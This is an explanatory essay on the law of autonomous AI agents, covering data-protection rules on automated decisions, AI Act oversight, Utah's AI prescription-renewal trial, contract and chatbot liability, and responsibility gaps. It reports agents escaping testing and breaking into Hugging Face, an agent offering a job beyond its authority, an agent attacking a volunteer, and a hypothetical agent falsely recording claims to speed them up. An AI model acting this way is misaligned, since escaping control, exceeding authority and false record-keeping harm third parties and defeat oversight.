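A refused £40 refund probably falls outside Article 22. The sum is small, and the refusal doesn't remove any legal right the customer had to the money. A lawyer could argue that withholding money someone is owed does affect their rights, but few customers would hire one over £40.

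The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would move it away from a ban with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that national governments appeared to have dropped this change from an early compromise text. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026 and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The original Article 22 therefore remains in force.

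### Britain's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, sums up the change as from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) now lets a machine alone make most decisions that significantly affect people. The organisation must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

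How this applies to a refund depends partly on what counts as a decision. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes the view that a system isn't making its own decision when it merely applies a rule a person has set. If the kitchenware shop refuses every claim made after thirty days, the owner made that decision. But the agent makes its own decision if it refuses a customer because their earlier claims look suspicious, since that requires a judgement about the person.

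The decision must also be significant, and a decision about £40 usually won't be. But according to the draft, a decision that barely affects most people can seriously affect someone in a vulnerable position. An organisation that can't reliably tell who those people are should apply the safeguards to everyone. The shop might only need to add two sentences to each refusal, saying that an AI agent made the decision and how to reach the owner.

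The ICO is stricter about what counts as human involvement. A person with the authority and knowledge to change each decision must consider it before it takes effect. Its example is an HR manager who reviews clocking-in records before warning a late employee, much as Andon Labs' staff reviewed the dismissal that Luna had recommended. Spot checks don't count, because some decisions go through without one. An owner who reads one refund in ten on Fridays may well catch a repeated mistake, but under the draft guidance all the refunds are still solely automated. A refund that somebody clicks to approve without considering it is also solely automated. The guidance wasn't final by 13 November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming.

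### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, so monitoring could be enough for some systems. But for some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

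These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products.

| Rule | State in December 2026 | A £40 refund | Choosing a barista |
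|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | In force; changes under negotiation | Probably outside the rule | No machine-only decision without an exception |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | In force since 5 February | Usually outside, unless the effect on the customer is serious | A machine may decide, with safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems | Not high-risk | High-risk, so people must be able to oversee the system |

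For low-stakes work, these rules mostly let the operator decide whether a human reviews the agent's decisions. They classify decisions by their effect on the person concerned, which is close to the test of whether an error harms someone who never agreed to the risk. They cover the combined effect of many small errors less well. If an agent wrongly refused £20 refunds to one in five customers with poor English, each refusal might be too small to count as significant, although discrimination law could still apply.

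### Utah's prescription trial

A prescription usually needs a doctor's approval, and Utah is testing whether the company Doctronic can phase out that approval. Doctronic's agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and sends approved renewals to a pharmacy. Fortune (2026) reports that state officials hope this will cut costs, prevent gaps in treatment and reduce the workload of rural doctors.

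In the first phase, a doctor reviews renewals for 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy. In the second, doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the agent makes it, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company. A patient in the second phase could already have taken the medicine when a doctor finds a mistake. Medical Economics (2026) instead gives the first threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would mean far more checks before the agent works alone.

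The agent is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. It passes uncertain cases to a doctor, and pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a doctor. These exclusions prevent some of the worst outcomes, but a wrong renewal can still cause irreversible harm, so the work isn't low-stakes in the way a refund is.

A run of 250 patients without a serious error would also prove little, because by the rule of three it is consistent with a serious error rate as high as one in 83. The same result across all 1,250 patients would lower that bound to one in 417. Both figures assume that the reviewing doctors would notice every serious error.

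The latest published results, from May 2026, cover the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in six or seven of every hundred requests, the agent would have renewed a prescription when the doctor disagreed. Some disagreements may be matters of judgement. Earlier in the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate risk", and that the office knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit to manipulate the system.

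The sample was small and the doctors worked for the company, though the state has begun an independent review. Five months after launch, a doctor still had to authorise every renewal, although Fortune had initially reported that patients needed no doctor.

The clinicians who oversee medical licensing in Utah say the trial took them by surprise, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). The state's licensing board asked for the trial to be suspended. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the later phases, in which doctors no longer approve the recommendations.

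Liability also becomes harder to determine at that point. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner authorises each renewal and presumably answers for it as for any other prescription. Later, an injured patient would have to seek compensation from Doctronic. The company's agreement with the state relaxes regulations but doesn't by itself determine whom a patient can sue. Doctronic has said it carries malpractice insurance covering the AI, which would help pay a claim but wouldn't establish who was at fault.

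### Contracts that nobody read

When an agent causes a loss, a supplier with an unpaid invoice has an easier legal case than an injured patient. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual", and it lets two such programs make a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. So if an American shop's agent orders the same sixty teapots twice, the owner can't get out of the second order just because nobody reviewed it.

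The drafters had simple programs in mind, but their official comments anticipated software that learns and suggested that courts could read the definition to include it. The E-SIGN Act, a federal law of 2000, similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

That condition matters when an agent exceeds its authority, as Claudius did when it offered an employee a job as a security guard. If a human manager had made the offer, a court would ask whether the applicant could reasonably believe that the manager had the power to hire. A court might ask a similar question about an agent that a company had put in charge of a shop. An operator can improve its position by telling suppliers in advance that orders above a set amount, such as £400, need a signature.

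Operators can also be liable for what an agent tells people. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said Moffatt could travel first and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. In February 2024 it ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

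The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to an agent that acts, since its operator has given it more power. The ruling rested on a lack of reasonable care, though, so a careful operator might have won.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state that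 it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

The state relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. It wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The penalty would be $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, and $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users as a violation.

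Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. Even a victory for California would not settle who answers for an agent that one company builds and another runs, because OpenAI did both. A shop owner who uses an agent controls its permissions but not its training.

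### When nobody made the decision

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over it and could have foreseen it. A shop owner who approves a refund has decided to pay it, but when an agent pays it alone, the owner may not know the claim exists and the model's developer has never heard of the shop. The agent chose the action, but it can't compensate anyone, and punishing it would mean little. On this view, full autonomy produces harms that no person can fairly be blamed for.

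Human approval doesn't always avoid this. A worker who clicks through forty prompts without reading them hasn't really made a decision but, as Green warned, may still take the blame. Approval does at least identify someone who could have refused.

The usual reply is that granting authority is a decision. The shop's owner chose the agent, gave it a payment key, set the £50 ceiling and stopped reading the refunds. Employers are already liable for much of the harm their employees do at work, whether or not a manager approved the particular act. The ICO takes this view of data protection. Its director of technology regulation said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

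Matthias's argument is mainly about blame, while the reply is mostly about who must remedy the harm. The difference hardly matters for a mistaken refund, because the owner bears the loss and could have expected it. The case is harder when an agent harms a stranger in a way nobody predicted.

### A harm nobody foresaw

Suppose the shop's agent starts recording chipped teapots as safety faults, because those claims go through faster. An online marketplace's software counts the reports and suspends the teapot maker for three weeks before Christmas. The maker, who has never dealt with the shop directly, loses £20,000. Neither the shop's owner nor the agent's developer had imagined that a refund code could cause such a loss.

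The owner seems to deserve little blame, so Matthias's argument fits the case fairly well. Under the reply, the owner should answer for the loss, but the potter might still recover nothing. The two had no contract, and a negligence claim generally requires harm of a foreseeable kind. Courts are also often reluctant to compensate a stranger for purely financial loss. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require proof of fault. But they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not lost sales.

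Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Hardly anyone could have predicted that a refund code would close a pottery's shop page, but by late 2026 an operator could reasonably have predicted that an agent might enter something false to complete a task. California describes the Hugging Face attack in similarly broad terms, as the predictable result of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. If courts accept such descriptions, few harms caused by agents will count as unforeseeable.

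There is a good case for making the operator pay even when the harm was unforeseeable. The owner gained from not having to read the refunds and could have bought insurance or limited what the agent could record, while the potter gained nothing and could not have prevented the loss. Such a rule would compensate the potter without treating the owner as having made the decision. However, it would be expensive for small businesses, because the shop's £200 daily limit on refunds does not cap a £20,000 claim. If the developer's training had made the agent prone to false entries, the owner should be able to recover part of the money from the developer.

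Any such rule also depends on finding the operator. An anonymous operator's agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer. To sue the operator, he would first have had to persuade a blog host or a code-sharing site to reveal who was behind the account.
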